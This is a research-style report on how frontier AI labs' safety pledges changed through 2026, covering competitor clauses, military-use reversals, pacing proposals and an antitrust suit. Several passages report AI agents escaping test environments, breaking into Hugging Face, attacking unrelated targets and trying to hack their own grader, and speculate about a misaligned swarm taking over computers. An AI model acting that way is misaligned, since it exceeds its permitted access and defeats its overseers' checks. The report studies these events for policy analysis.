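A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a company relax its safeguards, or makes its restraint conditional, because of what rivals do. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some cited competitors as a reason. Companies also revise their promises for reasons unrelated to rivals, so judging whether competition led to a change requires looking at its date, trigger and stated reason.

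### The clauses of 2025

Three frontier labs had competitor clauses in force by the middle of 2025.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | 4 February 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 14 May 2025 |
| Trigger | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Another developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
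| What the company may do | Leave some of its own protocols unadopted | Lower its safeguards against that danger | Lower the safeguards it requires |
| What it promises in return | Nothing in the clause itself | To announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer | To acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |

Google DeepMind reasoned that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them, so it described them as recommendations for the whole industry.

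OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on similar reasoning. A careless rival would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent less of it. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has acted and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), compressed all this into one bullet point. Fortune (2025) reported that the bullet point drew criticism. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded.

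Anthropic put its clause in a footnote to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It reasoned that once a rival had created a serious danger, Anthropic's own models would add little risk.

That argument is weaker than it looks when several companies use it. Suppose a careless lab's model creates a 10 percent chance of disaster each year, and each other lab that drops its safeguards adds one percentage point. Each of those other labs can truthfully call its own share small, but if four of them drop their safeguards for that reason, the risk rises to 14 percent.

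OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can loosen its safeguards. If two labs both kept this promise, they could not push each other into weaker safeguards, because the one that relaxed would still be the safer of the two and would give the other no justification for relaxing. But a third lab with very weak safeguards could lead both to weaken theirs almost to its level.

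### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to restrict a model's release and stop training stronger ones if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause training. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, the political climate favored competitiveness over regulation. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described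 security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Competition was more prominent in the press. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the pledge because of competition it expected.

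The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' behavior would commit Anthropic to do more.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
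| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

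The only promises to delay are in the first two rows, which cover a lab that is well ahead and an industry in which every leading lab is careful. Anthropic has made no promise to wait when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, the case in which the race models described earlier predict the most danger. It clarified in April 2026 that it would still strongly consider a pause in that case, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise to consider something.

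In the rewrite, Anthropic gave up a promise about more dangerous models that did not yet exist. It did not lower the safeguards on models it was already selling, and the company says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do.

### Revisions without a rival in them

Anthropic's change log shows that the company had loosened its policy before without mentioning competitors. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter set of safeguards, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard. It said the models did not warrant such protection.

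Other changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. An accurate count of policy changes would need to include these amendments but give more weight to the February rewrite, which was much larger.

The law is another possible cause, because California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which discourages ambitious promises. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their voluntary policies from their legal ones. Anthropic handles its legal duties in other documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose on 28 May, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. A company could therefore weaken its voluntary policy without changing what the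 law requires of it, or the reverse.

Legal deadlines may also explain why so many revisions came out around the same time. Anthropic's rewrite, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's governance framework all appeared between 24 February and 28 May. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of that period to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

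Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on 8 April, is the hardest revision to classify. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Meta described it as a more rigorous version of its original framework, needed because its models were becoming more capable. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the four companies that weakened their pause pledges, but does not say which of the four blamed competitors. Meta's revision is therefore evidence of a weaker pledge, but it provides little evidence about whether rivalry was the cause.

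### Copying, or the same problem

Unlike the private equity ventures of May 2026, these clauses were public, so companies could read their rivals' versions before writing their own. The clauses may not have appeared in the order the table shows. Anthropic's change log for March and May 2025 lists no new competitor clause, so the footnote probably dates from October 2024 or earlier. If so, Anthropic came first, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had months to study its text.

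Shared wording would be good evidence of copying, but the 2025 clauses have little of it. They differ on the trigger, what the company may relax, and what it owes the public afterward. The closest resemblance is between Google DeepMind's 2025 text and Anthropic's 2026 text, which both describe the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the industry. Anthropic may have borrowed the idea. It may also have reached it independently, since any company that thinks one lab cannot make the world safe alone needs a way to list measures it does not promise to take.

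OpenAI and Anthropic both use the phrase "race to the bottom", but that proves even less. Askell and colleagues were already analyzing AI safety in those terms in 2019, and many people in the field have learned to think about it that way, so the two companies could have written similar clauses without either imitating the other.

Google's clause shows that a lab doesn't have to be short of money to make its restraint conditional on what other companies do. The common factor was that each of the three was one of several companies near the front of AI development.

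### The reversal on military work

Between 2024 and 2026, the leading labs also relaxed their rules on military use. OpenAI removed its general ban on military and warfare uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic arranged with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, the same month it published its competitor clause. The Future of Life Institute says these four joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defense partnerships.

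The first and last of these changes were thirteen months apart, long enough for the later companies to have followed the earlier ones. But the companies also shared a potential customer with a large budget and a clear idea of what it wanted. Guitar Center was in a similar position to that customer when it persuaded five manufacturers to adopt the same pricing policy.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon helps to separate the customer's influence from that of rivals. Anthropic lost its contract for refusing to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's readiness to punish a refusal is compulsion in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, and competition made the threat stronger because the department could buy from someone else. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department at the end of February 2026, as the department's relationship with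 Anthropic broke down, and said that it had also kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whether those limits are looser than Anthropic's depends on the contract's wording and on who decides when a use has violated them.

A ban also covers only what it names. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite its refusal. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic kept its two bans under heavy pressure, which is real evidence about the company, but it had already joined the move into military work and could not see how the military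 was using its model.

### Inspectors who compete for drivers

Car inspections provide better evidence on what happens when customers can go elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. The driver pays the station and usually wants the car to pass, while the pollution from a car that should have failed harms everyone else. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

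Even a small rise in the pass rate can mean a large fall in standards, because most cars are clean. If 94 of every 100 cars should pass and a station passes 95, it has passed one in six of the cars it should have failed.

Competitors were not assigned to stations at random. Busy districts might have both more stations and newer cars, which would produce some of the same pattern. The lost customers are therefore important evidence, because they show why a station would be lenient. The study also found that new stations used leniency to attract business, at least where rules on what they could charge kept them from competing on price.

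The comparison fits the Pentagon dispute fairly well. The customer asked for a looser rule, the supplier refused, and the customer had other suppliers. It fits competitor clauses less well, because people who subscribe to Claude aren't asking Anthropic to weaken its protection against biological weapons. They want a better model sooner, and they put pressure on safeguards only when these delay the model or make it less useful. Labs can also win customers through price and quality. And New York had thousands of stations, while there are only a handful of frontier labs, each prominent enough that a lapse could make the news.

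Outside evaluators may be the closest parallel, because a lab that chooses its own reviewer is in much the same position as a driver choosing an inspection station. If many firms competed for this work, the New York result suggests that the lenient ones would get more of it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting the trust approve its reviewers, so the managers whose model is under review no longer make the final decision.

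### Restraint over hacking

In 2026, the labs also converged on holding back models that were good at hacking. Anthropic was the first, restricting access to Mythos that spring. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and that a run could cost less than $50.

The US government intervened later, in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. The order was an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so they are poor evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example. Government orders explain the suspension of Fable 5, but they do not explain the original decision on Mythos unless officials had privately asked for it.

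OpenAI took its largest step in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two events as the background. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, early tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company denied that it was merely reacting to the break-in.

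The monitoring in OpenAI's new safeguards takes roughly 20 percent more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so a training run that used to take 50 days would take 60 on the same chips. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as Sol, even though it was losing money and competing hard with Anthropic. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

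On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model, and required stronger safeguards, as the framework prescribed. But OpenAI had not kept to its own schedule. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, yet it was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it announced the rating.

A shared technical problem explains the timing better than OpenAI copying Anthropic does. Both companies had built models that could break into well-protected systems. Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, which it disclosed after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It also helped that Anthropic was holding back. Its most comparable models were restricted, and OpenAI's competitor clause applies only when another developer neglects its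 safeguards.

Hacking is also a danger the labs' own customers would notice. The break-in gave outsiders something specific to object to, and governments had an obvious interest in the flaws these models could find.

### What came before the looser rules

Several labs loosened their commitments after converging in two ways. As they reached a similar level of capability, they made their promises to pause conditional or dropped them. They also removed bans that stood in the way of defense contracts as they began to pursue that work. In both cases, keeping the old rule would have meant giving up something a rival could still have.

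Other shared commercial moves have no such record. Anthropic's rewrite took effect more than two months before the private equity ventures became public, although the talks with investors were probably already under way. In the two months after the announcement, Anthropic amended its policy twice, mostly to refine definitions and reporting. That summer OpenAI, which had been selling advertising since February, tightened its safeguards. The lack of an effect is unsurprising, because neither the ventures nor advertising gave a lab an obvious reason to skip a test for dangerous capabilities. By early December, Anthropic had been a listed company for only a few weeks, which is too short to judge the effect of public investors.

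So far, companies have also mostly loosened what they promise. The military reversal changed what they sold and to whom, but the competitor clauses concern future decisions. OpenAI would at least have to announce any adjustment it made under its clause, so outsiders would know it had been used. If OpenAI announced an adjustment and then weakened the safeguards on a model people could use, that would be much stronger evidence that competition loosens safety than the clause itself.

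All of this rests on three episodes: the pause pledges, the military bans and the models that could hack. Companies moved toward looser rules in two of them and stricter rules in one. If each episode were a coin toss, at least two of the three would go toward looser rules half the time. The episodes also aren't independent, because the same few companies appear in all of them and Anthropic and OpenAI supply most of the detail.

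## The 2026 calls to slow down, what followed, and the lawsuit

In June 2026 the leaders of the frontier labs were debating who should approve new AI models. By mid-September they were calling for the industry to develop those models more slowly, and subscribers had sued four of the companies, accusing them of agreeing to do so. Outsiders have more evidence about these events than about the private equity ventures, because the executives explained their reasons in public and OpenAI confirmed that it had been talking to its rivals.

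### Three proposals in five weeks

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his proposal on 10 June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that had gone in four years to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Within five weeks, Sam Altman of OpenAI had set out his own plan in the Financial Times, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published a third. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared each plan to an existing regulator.

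| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | The US agency that certifies aircraft | FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who would run it | The federal government | The industry would pay and the government would supervise | An international forum led by the United States |
| Main power | To block a release, from the first day | To review models before release, voluntarily at first | To certify countries and companies, and limit access to models and markets |

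All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them, and wanted the United States to lead. They also agreed that the rules should cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They disagreed mainly about who should make the final decision. Amodei would have let an agency stop a release immediately, while under Hassabis's plan a lab could at first decline the review.

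Copying does not explain the timing very well, because Axios lists an April preview of Altman's ideas, so he had begun before Amodei published. The federal government had also given the labs a reason to write that summer by restricting or delaying access, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that has just missed a release date because of an improvised order may well prefer written rules, even if it would rather have no rules at all.

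### The statement, the essay and the replies

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signers wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

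OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its policy chief, Lehane (2026), wrote that the labs needed shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without the government.

Three days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the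 internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. The first is for each lab to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety promises and to report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. The second is for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such talks difficult. The third is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and he wrote that progress would still seem fast. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

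The four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk had replied by 12:47 p.m. California time, when *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported their support. Hassabis responded the same day.

President Trump dismissed the campaign on Monday, calling fears about AI "a hoax". Altman said the same day that OpenAI would not wait for Congress, and on Tuesday Lehane told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

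### An opinion and a promise

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", which is an opinion about what the industry should do. He also called the commitment on evaluators a great idea and promised on OpenAI's behalf that "we will do the same". He gave no date, speed or limit for development. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the evaluator commitment as what OpenAI would match.

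The companies also differed over what the law allowed. Amodei thought the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver before rivals could hold certain conversations about safety. Altman and Lehane saw no need to wait for one.

By then the labs were moving toward Hassabis's version of outside oversight. They were exploring a standards body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had wanted the government to supervise such a body, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. That is a large change because it would make the body more like the chemical industry's early program than the nuclear industry's inspectors, who are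 backed by a federal regulator.

Amodei returned to legislation in a second essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) connects the timing to the Democrats' coming control of Congress. Judging by the headings in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei had already called on governments in September to require other frontier labs to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

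### Why the labs moved together

The large companies stood to gain from regulation in June as much as in September, so that gain cannot by itself explain why the talk moved from approving releases to slowing development. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a few days before the employees' statement, and the labs saw AI speeding up their own research. Both put pressure on more than one company. Anthropic had found similar, less serious incidents of its own, and OpenAI's chief scientist had written that the rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". But the break-in cannot explain the three regulatory proposals, which all came out before it was public.

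Employees also put pressure on the labs, much as firefighters had in the cities that reformed their civil service. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom had now signed the same statement. Murphy notes that an Anthropic employee had resigned days before the essay, accusing industry leaders of "gambling with our lives". An executive who hoped to keep such people had a reason to respond, whatever rivals did.

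Critics' first concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit its largest members. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed to get through a complicated certification process, and that startups do not. Lehane partly answers this concern by asking for rules that apply only to a handful of well-funded labs and exempt startups. A company trying to burden small competitors would be unlikely to ask for that exemption. The rules could still protect the leaders from a rival that grew big enough to threaten them, because it would have to start complying in full just as it caught up.

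Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous and is glad that Amodei said so. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a newsletter the same day, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, added that Amodei's concern was not great enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks.

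If the slowdown helped only the leader, the companies behind should have resisted it, but OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed it within hours. This is only weak evidence against Karpf's suspicion, because a company that is behind may also want to spend less on the race, and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slower race could raise profits at all four companies, which would make their agreement easier to explain but also more of a concern under competition law.

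Defenders can point to the broad support. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that such strong consensus among bitter rivals was a warning people ought to take seriously. The signers included safety researchers, who have less to gain than their employers from keeping competitors out, although many probably own shares.

The proposals are consistent with companies wanting restraint that binds everyone. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not other companies did, which is a relatively small burden. It left limits on pace, which could lose it customers, to a second step that depends on other companies. Its safety policy also separates what it will do alone from what depends on others, and OpenAI's reply did the same.

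The repeated game described earlier shows why the evaluators come first. In one version of that game, a lab should hold back if it sees at least a 27 percent chance that its rival will too. In another version, where a lab loses more by waiting alone, it needs 50 percent. Suppose a lab starts at 20 percent and then hears its rival endorse a slowdown. Endorsements are easy to give, so suppose a sincere rival would give one 90 percent of the time and an insincere rival 60 percent. The chance rises only to about 27 percent, barely enough in the first version. Now suppose evaluators inside the rival report that it is keeping its safety commitments, a report they would give 90 percent of the time for a sincere company and 20 percent for an insincere one. The chance rises from there to 63 percent, enough in both versions. The inputs are invented, but they show how much more a lab can learn from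 evaluators inside a rival than from the rival's post on social media.

Direct talks probably explain the speed. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before the essay appeared. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks, so the idea was not new to him. The companies' talks seem to have begun around August, too late to have produced the July statement. It is also unclear whether the talks covered pacing, or whether anyone outside Anthropic saw a draft of the essay.

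The order of events suggests that the summer's incidents did much to cause the change in September. The labs also wanted to bind their rivals, which explains why they made some promises unilaterally and left others conditional. They would have wanted this even without the break-in.

### What the labs did next

If this account is right, the labs should move quickly on steps each can take alone without losing ground to rivals, and change their release schedules only when something also restrains those rivals. The record up to early December 2026 fits that prediction, although anyone making it now already knows the results.

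OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice. It announced the first pause in August, before the essay was published, so the essay cannot have caused it. Fortune reported the second on 26 September, after OpenAI said that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A lab gives up far more by stopping training than by making an endorsement, so the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will act on a danger it has seen. But both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own containment, and a lab that paces in Amodei's sense would slow down before such a failure.

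There is less evidence on embedded evaluators. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, and Amodei linked to it in his September essay. But it came out 17 days before Altman's promise, and investigating one incident is different from working inside a company with ongoing, employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has a section on Anthropic's voluntary steps. An evaluator's own account of what it asked to see and what the company refused would be better evidence.

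Anthropic (2026) launched its new flagship on 9 November, just over eight weeks after the essay, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available by the middle of that month, when the research group Epoch AI (2026) compared the two models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Customers therefore saw no obvious slowdown. This didn't break a promise, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and a model released in November may have been mostly trained before September. To detect a hidden slowdown, an outsider would need to know when each lab finished training a model and how long it then spent testing it.

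The shared standards body was still a plan when The Information reported on its launch date, so it could not yet make any lab slow down.

OpenAI's support for legislation also deserves some credit, but less than it first appears to. On 9 September Lehane endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, including two that would set standards for independent safety assessors and AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of the four. Outsiders could have learned more from earlier support, when it might have changed votes.

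### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after the essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every paying subscriber in the country, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

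They allege a horizontal agreement (one between direct competitors) to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Stan (2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*) reports that they want a jury trial, damages of three times their losses and a court order against the agreement.

The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and that Lehane was the one who confirmed it. They rely on executives' statements and press reports, and cite no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says the danger is leaving AI safety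 to private agreements among powerful for-profit companies. Karpf, who wants stronger regulation, makes much the same complaint.

Amodei's remarks about a waiver are central to the case. He had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs say that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency ordered the companies to act. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

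But Amodei was writing about conversations he wanted to have, and a company that asks for permission may plan to wait for it. Altman's answer helps the plaintiffs more because he said OpenAI would not wait. However, the sentence Fortune quotes, which follows a remark on consistent safety requirements, is about beginning "the work of providing this confidence". He could have meant tests and evaluators, without any slowdown.

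The alleged harm is that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Suppose an upgrade was worth $5 a month to each subscriber and an agreement delayed it by three months. Each subscriber would lose $15. The court would triple that to $45, so ten million subscribers would be owed $450 million. But the plaintiffs would first have to show when the upgrade would have arrived without the agreement.

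### The strong and weak links

The plus factors do not all point the same way.

| Evidence | How it helps the plaintiffs | The companies' likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A public proposal and same-day replies | Each company could see that the plan called for joint action | They shared an opinion about the industry and promised no particular pace |
| Weeks of direct talks | Rivals really did communicate | The talks were about safety, for which Lehane cites the airlines as a precedent |
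| The cost of slowing alone | A lab would want assurances before it held back | Nobody has shown that any lab held back |
| The remarks about a waiver | The companies knew of the legal risk | They raised the question openly |
| A shared motive | A slower race could save them all money | Any group of competitors could have that motive |

The first two are the strongest. In most cases about parallel conduct, the plaintiffs have to infer that the companies communicated. Here one defendant's policy chief announced at a briefing that they had. The exchange of 12 September also resembles the cinema operator's open letter in *Interstate Circuit*, although in that case the film distributors imposed the ticket prices the letter requested. If the court reads Altman's "we will do the same" as acceptance, he accepted the proposal on evaluators, and a subscriber would have trouble showing that an evaluator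 had made ChatGPT worse.

The plaintiffs' case is weakest in connecting the statements to the harm. They sued six days after the alleged agreement, which left almost no time for it to affect a product. The companies have since released new flagship models, and OpenAI gave its own specific reason for its September pause. Pointing to the companies' shared motive adds little, since the judges in the guitar case rejected that argument.

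The evidence also differs between defendants. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners in the talks, and the reports on the standards body name the same three companies. SpaceXAI is not on either list. The case against SpaceXAI therefore seems to depend mostly on Musk's public reply, and a court could dismiss the claims against it while letting those against the others continue.

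Press coverage up to early December shows no ruling in the case. The court will probably first decide whether the complaint plausibly alleges an agreement, as *Twombly* requires. Whether a concern for safety could justify such an agreement is a separate legal question. If the complaint meets the *Twombly* standard, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' records of the August and September talks, which would show whether the companies discussed how fast to develop their models or only how to test them.

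## Judging whether cooperation on safety is lawful

If a court found that frontier labs had agreed to slow down, it would still have to decide whether the agreement was legal. US antitrust law lets competitors agree on many things, including technical standards and joint research. A pause that binds every lab might reduce the danger from AI more than any other agreement, but it closely resembles the deals that the law treats most harshly.

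### The two tests

Almost any contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Judges use two tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, some agreements are automatically illegal. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors agreed to fix prices, for example, the judge will not hear evidence that the prices were fair or that the companies meant well. Courts reserve this rule for agreements that, in their experience, almost always harm customers.

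The rule of reason applies to most other agreements and has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then explain how it helps competition, such as by improving a product or lowering costs. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit while restricting competition less.

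The test a court applies often decides the case. The law professor Michael Carrier examined 222 rule-of-reason decisions from 1999 to 2009 and found that courts had dismissed 97 percent of the cases at the first step, which the per se rule does not include.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could fall under the per se rule, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily apply this rule to agreements to limit output. The Court made an exception in that case and applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still struck down the NCAA's limits on televised college football. Labs would find it harder to qualify for the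 exception, since each of them can build and sell a model alone.

An agreement to delay releases is more likely to be lawful if it is part of a larger joint project. Suppose two labs build a shared facility to test whether models can help someone make a biological weapon, and agree not to release any model they send there until its tests are finished. The delay supports a project that produces something new, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. Without the facility, the labs would have to defend the delay on its own.

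### Why safety is a difficult defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code barred members from discussing fees with customers until the customers had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, calling it a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

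The Court held that a judge applying the rule of reason may ask only how an agreement affects competition, so it did not decide whether cheaper engineering would be more dangerous. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and companies that disagree have to persuade Congress to change the law. The Court also pointed out that cars, drugs, food and many other products can hurt people if companies make them badly. An exception for dangerous products would therefore leave the law with little effect.

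A lab could still defend some cooperation by showing that it makes competition work better. Askell and colleagues noted that customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model. If the labs agreed to publish results from the same tests, customers could compare their models and choose the safer ones. A pause is harder to defend this way because it gives customers nothing new to compare.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and most of the people who would suffer have no part in any sale. A court might therefore treat a closely monitored pause more charitably. An antitrust expert on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagrees. The expert, whom the business lobby does not name, argues that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies and officials would soon ask courts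 to weigh other social goals too.

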